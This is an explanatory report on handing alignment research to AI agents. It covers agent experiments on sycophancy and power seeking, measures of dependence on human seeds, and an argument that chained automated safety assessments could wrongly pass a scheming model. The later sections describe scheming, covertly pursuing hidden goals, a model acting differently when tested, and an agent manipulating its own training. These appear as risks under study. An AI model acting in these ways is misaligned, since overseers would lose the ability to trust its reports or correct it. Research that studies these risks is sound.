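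The results also depended on which methods the agents were allowed to use. On sycophancy, the unrestricted agents closed 26.4 per cent of the gap. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed 4.5 per cent, even though they could create any examples they liked. Also letting them pull the model's predictions towards those of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 per cent. These are single runs too, but the differences are much larger than those in the table. As with the uncertainty inequality in mathematics, changing which solutions people allowed had a bigger effect than a long search within the narrower set.

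### Published techniques and a demand for novelty

The unguided agents mostly chose techniques already popular in the literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that agents at Arcadia Impact, another group that automates alignment research, also tried equivalent strategies when researchers reran a task.

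The agents did improve on the published techniques. About three quarters of the sycophancy methods used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The agents steered the model away from sycophantic answers, then trained it on the less sycophantic answers that resulted. Activation steering is also a published technique, so the winning method combined two known ideas. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from imitation to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better. But preference optimisation was in the literature too, so switching to another family of methods during a run didn't necessarily take the agents beyond their seeds.

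Convergence didn't seem to hurt the scores. Diversity declined slightly over a typical run while the best score kept rising, and agents that explored more families did no better. Agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. If a published technique works well, agents may lose little by settling on it early, but the scores can't show whether an untried family would have done better.

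Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives by requiring novelty. In two extra searches, an AI judge that could look up earlier work rated how surprising each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 100, and only proposals rated above 60 went ahead. The panel below shows the best methods' surprise ratings and benchmark scores.

| | Surprise rating | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, no filter | 39 | 23% |
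| Sycophancy, novelty filter | 64 | 34% |
| Power seeking, no filter | 42 | 41% |
| Power seeking, novelty filter | 66 | 41% |

The agents could evidently produce less obvious methods when they had to, and these scored at least as well as the usual ones. So the agents' habit of choosing popular techniques doesn't limit what they can propose. Gurkan and colleagues saw something similar in program edits, where the wording of a request greatly changed how many structures a model produced.

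In the Petri audits, though, the novel method was far safer than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Each search ran only once. The agents could also resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so they may partly have learned to describe their methods in a way that the judge rated as surprising. A rating in the sixties means only an unusual combination or a new component made from known ingredients. The judges reserved ratings above 80 for a new mechanism.

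Without the filter, the human ideas were slightly more novel. Three AI models gave the 30 human ideas an average surprise score of 42, compared with 33 for typical agent ideas and 36 for the agents' winning methods. The agents' higher benchmark scores therefore didn't come from more original ideas.

### A test on an early version of Claude

Most of the August experiments used small target models, but Anthropic may eventually want agents to align their own successors. As a first test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

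The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected solutions that made any of them significantly worse or made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

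Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison covers only the ten failures in the audit, while production training must address many other behaviours. The agent tried to raise its Petri score, which was also the final measure of success, so this experiment had no held-out test. The result shows that an agent can quickly find useful training data for a strong model when people specify the faults to correct. It doesn't show whether human research ideas would have helped, because no run started from one.

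### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two studies tested different kinds of guidance under different conditions.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weaker teacher | Seven known alignment failures |
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Guidance | A different vague theme for each agent | One detailed human idea for the whole team |
| Literature | Working code for published methods | A survey of published methods, plus web search |
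| Teams per condition | 1 | 30 |
| Effect of guidance | PGR of 0.97, against just under 0.69 | No clear difference |

Neither study found a clear benefit from specific ideas. Those that Claude wrote in advance did harm in April, and those from human researchers made no clear difference in August. Only the April study tested vague themes, and it found a large benefit. A theme such as "use interpretability tools" leaves an agent free to drop a method that fails and try another of the same kind. A complete proposal gives it less freedom, and once the agent has tested the proposal and found something better on the leaderboard, it has little reason to return to it. This may be why the April agents stayed diverse, while the August agents soon moved from the five human ideas to a single family of methods.

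Access to the literature could also explain the difference. The August agents began with a survey that listed many possible methods, so even a team without a human idea had plenty of directions to choose from. Wen and colleagues list no such survey among the April agents' resources, only code for a few published methods. The themes may therefore have given the April agents the variety that the August agents got from the survey. This fits the results, but the August agents still converged despite the survey, so variety at the start can't fully explain the difference.

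Diversity may also matter more on some problems than on others. The published methods for weak-to-strong supervision recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that settled on a familiar family of methods could miss a lot of possible improvement. For several of the August failures, a popular technique worked well after some refinement, so agents that all chose it missed less.

The newer model, Opus 4.8, may need less guidance, perhaps because it is better at noticing that an approach has stopped working or knows more of the relevant research from its training data. But the problem, the literature and the type of guidance also changed between April and August, and nobody has yet given the April themes to the August agents.

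## How to measure dependence on human starting points

Several things changed at once between the April and August studies, so nobody can tell which of them produced the different results. A direct measurement of seed dependence would change only one seed. This is possible for every kind of seed, but some measurements take far more resources than others, and those that take the least leave the model's training data unchanged.

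### Changing one seed at a time

Take the starting artefact as the seed to vary. A full experiment would have four conditions:

- **None:** an empty file and a description of the required output.
- **Minimal:** a program that runs but contains no useful idea, like the tiny circles.
- **Typical human:** a program by a competent person.
- **Best human:** the strongest program anyone has.

Every run gets the same model version, prompt, evaluator and budget, and each condition gets many runs. The mobile-network experiment by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari comes closest. They also fixed the prompt and declared their success criteria before the first run. Without that precaution, experimenters can easily improve the prompt for one condition after seeing that condition do badly.

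The "typical human" condition needs many different programs, ideally a new one for each run. A single program can help or hurt because of one detail, as the speed formula did in the mobile-network experiment.

A better starting program usually has two advantages, a higher score and more knowledge. To separate their effects, an experimenter could take the best human program and set its adjustable numbers badly, so that it keeps its knowledge but loses its high score. If runs from this version finish as high as runs from the original, the knowledge mattered more than the starting score. The tuning gap relies on the same split between a program's structure and its settings.

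The same design works for research directions and for papers. It is harder to apply to the evaluator, because different evaluators score runs on different scales. The experimenter then has to judge all the results with a separate test that none of the runs optimised for.

Removing human starting points one at a time isn't always enough, because they can overlap. For example, if the starting points are a good program and a literature survey, the experiment should test all four combinations: both, only the program, only the survey, and neither.

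### A persistence ratio

One number can summarise how much of a seed's head start survives the search:

persistence ratio = (final score from strong seed − final score from weak seed) / (strong seed's own score − weak seed's own score)

The final scores are averages over many runs. This ratio is a proposal made here and not an established measure.

In a hypothetical example, the weak seed scores 0.20 and the strong seed 0.60. After short runs, the averages are 0.55 and 0.75, so the gap has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.20 and the ratio is 0.5. After long runs, the averages are 0.80 and 0.82, and the ratio is 0.05. The choice of seed can therefore look important or unimportant depending on the budget, so a ratio means little unless the budget is reported with it.

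The mobile-network results allow a rough calculation with real data. The fixed-threshold rule scored −0.048 and the expert's rule 0.541, and runs started from them ended at 0.529 and 0.677 respectively. The gap between the final scores divided by the gap between the starting scores is 0.148 / 0.589, or about 0.25. This ratio is approximate because the seeds' scores and the final scores come from different simulated episodes. With ten runs per seed, its 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, from roughly 0 to 0.5.

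A ratio below 0 means that the stronger seed led to worse results. In the same experiment, the "prompting" program started 0.093 higher than the greedy program and finished 0.172 lower, which gives a ratio of about −1.8. The figure is this large partly because the two seeds' scores were close, and dividing by a small difference magnifies any noise, so the ratio works best when the seeds' scores are far apart.

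A ratio above 1 means the gap grew during the search. The strong seed might contain knowledge that later improvements build on and that never appears in runs from the weak seed. That would be a stronger kind of dependence than a lasting head start.

Score ceilings can make the ratio misleadingly low. If no program can score above 0.83, the long runs in the invented example have almost reached the limit from both seeds. The strong seed was evidently unnecessary for that problem, but it might still matter on a harder one. One remedy is to record how many proposals each run needs to reach a fixed score, such as 0.75. This count will show whether a seed halves the number of proposals needed, even if all runs end with the same score. Another is to choose problems on which runs fall far short of the best known result, as the searches on the kissing problem in eleven dimensions did.

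The ratio is also distorted in the other direction, because the archive includes the seed. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari point out that a seeded run therefore can't return a program with a lower search score than its seed. If runs from the weak seed end at 0.50 and the strong seed scores 0.60, the ratio is at least 0.25 even if the search doesn't improve the strong seed. Using held-out scores weakens this guarantee but doesn't remove the problem.

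With more than two seeds, one can plot final scores against the seeds' own scores, fit a line, and use its slope in place of the ratio. Chen and colleagues already have suitable data, because they scored each of the 30 human ideas by itself and also started a run from it. Fitting a separate line for each alignment failure would show whether better ideas led to better results, without any new runs. It would be uninformative for reward hacking and social bias, where every human idea scored zero.

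### What a null result can rule out

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without. How much that excludes depends on how much the final scores vary between runs of the same kind. If the standard deviation is s and each group has n runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = s × √(2/n).

If the standard deviation is 15 points and each group has 30 runs, the standard error of the difference between two group means is about 3.9 points. An experiment of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 11 points, or 2.8 standard errors. It would detect an effect of 5 points only about a quarter of the time.

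The 15 points are an assumption based on Chen and colleagues' test of the agents' resources. In that test, repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions, the largest of which was 12 points. The table shows the smallest effect, in points, that an experiment would detect 80 per cent of the time under other assumptions.

| Runs per group | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 15 | Standard deviation of 20 |
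|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| 30 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 140 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The first row applies to the jailbreak experiment, which had seven runs per group. Unless jailbreak scores vary unusually little, that experiment could have missed quite a large benefit from human ideas.

Reporting a confidence interval is more useful here than only saying that a difference was not significant. If the two groups of 30 had the same average, the 95 per cent interval would run from −7.6 to +7.6 points. That would rule out a benefit of 10 points but not one of 5. On sycophancy, where the agents' best method closed 26 per cent of the gap, 5 points would be almost a fifth of the improvement.

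Anyone who wants to show that a seed doesn't matter should first decide what range of effects would be negligible, then collect enough runs for the whole interval for the estimated effect to fall within that range. A run with five agents working the full 48 hours at $4 per agent-hour costs $960, excluding graphics processors. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 280 such runs, or about $270,000.

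### Tracing a method to its sources

Scores can't show whether a result contains new ideas. Two sets of runs could finish with the same score and a persistence ratio of zero because both ended up with the same published technique. A more direct approach is to break the winning method into components and look for an earlier source for each.

Chen and colleagues print enough detail to try this on the agents' best method for deception. It has roughly five components:

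- It trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agents' write-up cites earlier work for this.
- It uses prompts built from simple templates, which the write-up compares with a 2023 paper on sycophancy.
- It teaches the model to keep obeying harmless formatting instructions, an idea that the write-up relates to 2024 work on which instructions a model should put first.
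- It changes only the model's attention layers, through a small add-on. Both the add-on and the reason for leaving the other layers alone come from papers of 2021.
- It pairs each false statement with a true one in otherwise identical wording. The write-up presents this as the method's own contribution.

So at most one of the five components is new, and whether it counts as new depends on how narrowly one defines a component. Experiments of all kinds have long used matched pairs that differ in a single feature, but using them for this purpose may be new.

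The exercise also shows why someone other than the agent has to do the tracing. The human and agent write-ups for deception both cite a paper on consistency under the same document number. The human write-up lists it as "Bias-augmented consistency training", from 2024, while the agents' write-up lists a different title, different authors and the year 2025. The document number dates from March 2024, so the agents' reference is probably garbled.

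*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains why such errors are common. A language model keeps no record of which documents it learned the content of a passage from, and when users ask for references, it often invents them. Even a system that looks up papers may list sources that don't match the ones it used. A log of the papers an agent opened is better evidence, but it doesn't show what the model already knew.

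In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such documents seemed. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased existing work, with a one-to-one match between the methods, or borrowed heavily from it. The researchers who wrote the source papers checked these findings. The copied documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors failed to catch them.

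An expert who is told to search for similarities may find too many, so the check by the original authors matters. The experts could also miss sources they didn't know. The audit is from early 2025, so 24 per cent is a poor estimate for current systems. Telling experts to search for similarities is still useful, because an expert who only rates how new an idea feels can easily miss a close precedent.

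Auditors also need records of how a system ran. Only 38 per cent of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed came with the execution traces or random-number settings needed to reproduce a run. For the rest, an outsider can examine the final result but not how the system arrived at it.

### Labels, judges and distances

Tracing every component takes hours, so large studies usually have an expert or a model assign a label or a score instead. Li and colleagues did this and found novel approaches in 1.2 per cent of solutions.

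Besides the surprise ratings, Chen and colleagues had their AI judges score each method on how dissimilar it was to anything published. The two measures can differ because an obvious idea may never have been published. The judges had to name the papers they compared each method with. The human ideas averaged 45, the agents' winning methods 42 and typical agent ideas 37. A score from 41 to 60 means that a method is recognisably related to existing techniques but has a substantial component or combination that no single earlier method contains.

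Any such judge needs testing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test from physics that accepts empty results. Researchers often accept a simplified description of a complicated system if the description can predict its own future. A description that maps every state of the system to zero passes this test because zero always stays zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, though it contains no information about any of them. The paper recommends measuring how often a test accepts candidates known to be worthless and how often it accepts candidates known to be good.

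To test a novelty judge, the worthless candidates could be published methods in new wording, and the good ones could be methods that were new when they appeared, judged only against earlier papers. If the judge calls 2 per cent of the reworded copies novel and then calls 1.2 per cent of an agent's solutions novel, the second result is no evidence of novelty. The reworded copies also need to be hard to spot, because the same paper shows that a test can reject every worthless candidate and still accept many claims that further experiments don't support.

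Distances between methods take even less work to measure. One way is to assign each method to a family and measure how many families a set of runs covers, as the entropy calculations did. Another is to turn each method's description into a list of numbers with a text encoder, a model that places texts with similar content close together, and find the closest published method. But a current encoder has been trained on later papers, so it may place two ideas close together only because someone has since combined them. *SciTBERT* (2026) offers a possible remedy, a separate encoder for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on papers, patents and web text from up to the end of that year. An auditor could use the 2022 encoder to measure how far a 2023 method was from earlier work.

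Text distances mix differences in wording with differences in ideas. A paraphrase in unusual vocabulary may score as far from its source, and a sentence that reverses a known method may score as close to a description of that method. Text distances are still useful for choosing which methods an expert should read first.

### Varying what a model has read

Researchers can also change part of a model's training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained open models on datasets that differed in a controlled way. One task was to write the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The other was to propose changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An output counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a correct answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff,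 the date its original training data ended.

The researchers varied the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training set, which they call monofacts. They did this because of an old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. If a sample of 1,000 observations contains 200 facts that occur only once, the chance that the next observation will be new is about 20 per cent. A well-calibrated model trained on this sample should likewise give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements it has never seen, some of which are discoveries and some errors.

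To separate the two, Uzunoglu and colleagues divide unseen statements into a "frontier" of plausible candidates and a much larger mass of arbitrary falsehoods. Let μ be the share of monofacts and ρ the part of the model's unseen probability that goes to arbitrary falsehoods. Suppose each frontier candidate is true with a probability between α and β. If calibration and sampling errors are negligible, the model's expected probability of stating a discovery satisfies

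α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ βμ.

With invented values of μ = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, it lies between 3.6 and 10 per cent. Both limits rise in proportion to μ. Under the same theory, a model that explores candidates with a 50 per cent chance of being true will produce, on average, one falsehood for each discovery.

The experiments agreed with the theory. A larger share of monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields, across two model families and different amounts of reasoning. The variety of the training set didn't explain the effect, which weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

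This is evidence of dependence on training data because Uzunoglu and colleagues changed that data directly. But the experiment tested only a narrow kind of discovery. The answers had a known format, and finding another material that fits a specification is very different from finding a new family of methods. The models also kept everything they had learned in their original training, so the experiment varied only the last stage of training.

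### Problems from after the cutoff

A cheaper method is to leave the model unchanged and choose problems whose published solutions it can't have read. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) took 1,214 papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and had a model rewrite each abstract as a problem statement without the solution. Models with earlier knowledge cutoffs then proposed solutions without access to any papers. An AI judge decided whether each proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

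Mishra and colleagues found that the models succeeded on more than 70 per cent of the problems but closely matched the published solution less than 19 per cent of the time. They see this as a sign of real problem-solving rather than recall. The models did well on familiar kinds of methods but failed when a solution needed an analogy from another field.

In a separate blind test, 20 researchers compared the models' proposals with published solutions to problems from ICLR 2026. Leaving out ties, they preferred the proposals 73.5 per cent of the time for solving the problem and 65.2 per cent of the time for originality. They saw no clear difference in feasibility.

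These are judgements of written proposals, and many proposals that look sound fail when someone runs them. The judge for the 1,214 problems, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the models being tested. More importantly, a proposal that differs from one published solution may still match another paper. The low rate of rediscovery shows only that the models rarely reproduced one particular answer, not that their answers were new. The problem statements are also a human starting point, because they came from people who had already found a way to make the problem solvable.

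### Models that stop at a past date

A stricter test is to train a model only on texts from before a certain date and see whether it can find something that people discovered later. Researchers have to train this model from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of what came later, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

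Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as the helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no such rediscovery so far.

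In their most relevant experiment, Levine and colleagues gave models with no programming in their training data a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. The models solved some, and performance improved slowly with model size, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The models therefore depended almost entirely on the programs in the prompt. In one case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

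If these models failed to rediscover relativity, the result would be hard to interpret, because the models are also weak. Much of their training text comes from error-prone scans. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70 per cent after simple cleaning. So Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. The twin does better on average, but removing questions that make no sense for 1930 roughly halves the gap.

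A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training data through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The 1930 model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Its training to hold conversations used current Claude models, which may also have introduced later knowledge.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports how well several such models predict material dated before and after their cutoffs. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. For the 1930 model it rises from 1.138 before the cutoff to 1.605 after it, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio for Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, is almost the same, at 1.42 around its 2023 cutoff. By this measure the 1930 model appears free of leaked later text, although Levine and colleagues know that it isn't. An average over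 many events can't rule out a few leaks, and a single leaked paper could spoil a test of rediscovery.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes a cheaper compromise. An ordinary model can look up only papers from before a chosen date, though its training may have included later work, which is openly declared as a risk. In the protocol, which has a pilot in astronomy, systems propose research questions, and these are compared with what scientists went on to study. Unlike the other tests, this one addresses whether a system can go beyond its starting work by asking something new. But scientists don't always pursue the best questions, so a system could do well by predicting which topics will become fashionable.

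The methods in this section change different seeds:

| Method | What it changes or compares | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from different programs or ideas | Starting artefact or research direction | Literature, formulation, evaluator, training data |
| Looking up only old papers | Published literature | Later knowledge from training |
| Problems from after the cutoff | Access to one published solution | All earlier knowledge and the problem statement |
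| Controlled training sets | Part of the training data | The model's original training |
| Date-limited models | All training data after a date | Earlier knowledge and the prompt |
| Source tracing and novelty labels | The finished method with published work | Every seed |

### An affordable test for alignment research

Deception would be a good subject for a first test because the human ideas for it varied so much in quality. The best closed 68 per cent of the gap, while all six averaged about 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so another group would not have to rebuild the system.

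The test would have four groups of 20 runs. One group would start with no method, one with a plain training script that closes almost none of the gap, one with the best human idea, and one with an idea chosen at random from the other five. Each run would use five agents for 12 hours, a quarter of the original limit, but the August agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. At $4 per agent-hour, a run would cost $240 and all 80 would cost $19,200, not counting graphics processors. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on a single run in April.

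If the standard deviation is again 15 points, 20 runs per group would usually detect a difference of about 13 points. The best idea and the plain script differ by about 68 points at the start, so the test could detect a persistence ratio of 0.2 or more. If the two groups finished level, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would be about ±0.14, so at least 86 per cent of the head start would have disappeared. A few runs should continue for the full 48 hours to show whether any remaining gap keeps shrinking.

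The same 80 runs could also test the effect of giving agents the literature. Half of each group would receive the survey of published methods, and none would have web access. Comparing the 40 runs with the survey to the 40 without it would usually detect a difference of 9 points, about what the August researchers saw between single runs when they removed the survey. The runs would also give a first indication of whether a human idea matters more when the agents have no survey, but measuring that interaction equally well would take about four times as many runs.

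At the end, the experimenters would score every winning method on a benchmark that no agent had optimised for. Two experts who didn't know which group a method came from would sort the winners into families and trace their components. The experimenters would mix some disguised published methods in with the winners. Labelling the 80 winners would add $12,000 if each expert spent half an hour per method and earned $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

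Every run would still use a model that has probably read about consistency training, the technique behind the best known methods for deception. A model whose training data ended before the first paper on the technique, in early 2024, would lack that knowledge, but a model that old would probably be too weak to do the research.

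## What follows for handing alignment research to AI

AI companies plan to hand much of their research to AI, and have planned this without measuring how much the agents' results depend on the human work they start from. How much that matters depends on which part of the work the agents would take over. Agents seem able to make do without a human research direction on some problems, but so far people have nearly always supplied the evaluator.

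### The plans

In the best-known early plan, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it with vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had four years and 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on the April study of weak-to-strong supervision.

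OpenAI now aims to automate AI research as a whole. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless hopes for a slowdown.

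Wen and colleagues at Anthropic expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would look for scores that agents can raise without overfitting. Anthropic reasons that agents can run so many cheap experiments that they may not need "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. The company also hopes that progress on problems with a score will help with problems that lack one. If agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, people could use it to train agents to judge things that are harder to score, such as whether a research project is well planned.

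In Anthropic's plan, people stop supplying research directions but keep supplying evaluators, at least at first. To replace human experts completely, an automated researcher would have to supply both.

### How a safety assessment can mislead without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that a plan of this kind could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

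They imagine a series of increasingly capable agents. Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This estimate is the overall safety assessment. If it is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, and people do a smaller share of the work each time. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming. Their argument then runs as follows:

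1. Nobody can safely measure the alignment of a very capable model directly, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what these substitutes reveal about the real model is a fuzzy task. It has no clear criterion of success, and human judgement on it is unreliable.
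3. Agents learn such tasks from human feedback, so training favours work that looks right to reviewers. The errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
4. Agents share training data and often the same weights, reviewers share biases, and both use the same concepts and methods. Their errors therefore tend to point the same way.
5. Whoever combines the results treats them as more independent than they are, and the overall safety assessment comes out too confident.
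6. The company deploys the model before anyone finds the mistake.

The last step makes alignment different from most sciences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. The mistake lasted decades without doing serious harm, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and the theory of relativity showed they should. A company that deploys a misaligned superintelligence may not get a chance to correct its assessment.

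To see how the third step works, suppose an untrained agent makes 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they would miss. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove almost all of the 80 and none of the 20. The work would then look nearly flawless to the reviewers despite the 20 hidden errors. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to check file names.

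For the fifth step, they describe ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To see how much this could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 50 per cent before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that even after all ten papers there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers show nothing and the chance of scheming is still 50 per cent. The overall chance of scheming is then at least 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, which is about 3,000 times as high. Another hundred papers that assume the same theory would not bring it below 5 per cent.

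The shared theory in this example is a seed. Agents might have learned it from the literature, and comparing runs with different starting programs would not reveal their dependence on it, because every run would contain it.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same tool to look inside a model. Others can suddenly become important. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. People now design the measures of alignment, but agents may start to design their own, and a flaw in such a measure would spread to every later study that tried to improve that measure.

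Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks, and neither is ready. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope of learning to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. The other way is scalable oversight, which uses AI to extend what people can evaluate, for instance by having two AIs debate a question or by dividing it into simpler parts. But the answers to the parts are probabilities that depend on each other, and existing methods can't combine them well.

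### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues answer that their experiments avoid the problem because an objective benchmark decides whether a method works. This is a fair answer for sycophancy or jailbreaks, but they grant that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their answer also leaves open who decides whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

Another reply, from an online discussion of the paper, is that people already know that AI-written research contains hidden errors and will trust it less. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity, and people won't become overconfident. A million AI-written papers might shift opinion only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, and decision-makers would stay close to their earlier beliefs.

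This would help, but distrusting each paper a little doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. In the example above, suppose that readers treat each result as only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Ten papers then lower the chance of scheming to about 1.7 per cent, which is no longer wildly overconfident. But agents can write papers quickly, and thirty papers would lower it to about 1 in 190,000. Readers need to know what the papers have in common and discount the whole body of work for it.

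Software could help to keep track of this. One researcher has been building an interface that shows which datasets and assumptions different findings share, so that people can see which results lose support if one of these turns out to be wrong. The researcher has not yet made a version good enough to replace an ordinary workflow.

A specialist in testing physical AI systems, such as robots, argues that fuzzy tasks make up less of the work than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and have methods for finding kinds they missed. They can therefore answer part of the question of whether a system is safe by measurement. The specialist concedes that this approach doesn't help with combining related evidence and can't show whether a test is relevant to alignment. It also works badly if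 a model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

Some readers had pictured a different plan, in which AI systems build a complete theory of alignment from scratch, rather than only assessing one model after another. A theory with proofs would need less fuzzy judgement, but someone would still have to decide whether its definitions describe real models. The committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof faced the same kind of question, but had a much clearer idea of what the theorem should say.

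### Research that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks some alignment research is very hard to evaluate. In a 2025 essay, he argues that people should automate the part that is easier to evaluate and use it to help with the rest.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They can judge some work just by checking whether a number goes up, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, people also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check a proof. They can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a much weaker record of settling disagreements in philosophy than in physics or biology.

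Much alignment research is empirical, since it consists of experiments on models. Other parts are conceptual, such as describing new ways AI could go wrong, proposing methods that nobody can test yet, or judging whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Even a very abstract idea counts as empirical here if it makes predictions that people can test, as relativity did.

Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that can safely do all alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that getting there mostly takes a large amount of the empirical work that people already do. Once AI can do that work, it could improve the evaluation of conceptual research in two ways:

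- It could test methods for judging a piece of research, such as debates between AIs, and invent new methods. Researchers could, for example, give non-experts questions that only experts can answer and see which kind of AI help makes their judgements more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments of this sort too.
- It could study the system that produced the research, by examining its internal workings or by measuring how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't.

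Carlsmith also expects a lot of help from outside alignment. Companies want AI to do biology, business strategy and AI development, which raise similar evaluation problems, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve them.

He also describes limits to this case. Experiments on evaluation methods are hardest to run on the questions that most resemble conceptual alignment research, because nobody knows the right answers. Even the best methods might not achieve much. A huge team of people without training in physics probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, however cleverly they divided the work. The commercial help could also come too late, since AI might speed up its own development before it can do other sciences well. One critic adds that AI development can ultimately be judged by measures like revenue and can recover from a failed attempt, while alignment has neither advantage.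 If so, AI development may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues most over the empirical work itself. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for, how to set up a situation and how to interpret what the model does. Carlsmith thinks that people make such calls well enough in other sciences. Much depends on whether researchers discover a bad call before it does harm. Later experiments usually expose a biologist's wrong interpretation, and the same is true in alignment research on models too weak to do damage. Carlsmith's approach is therefore most convincing if most of the automated work happens while models are still that weak.

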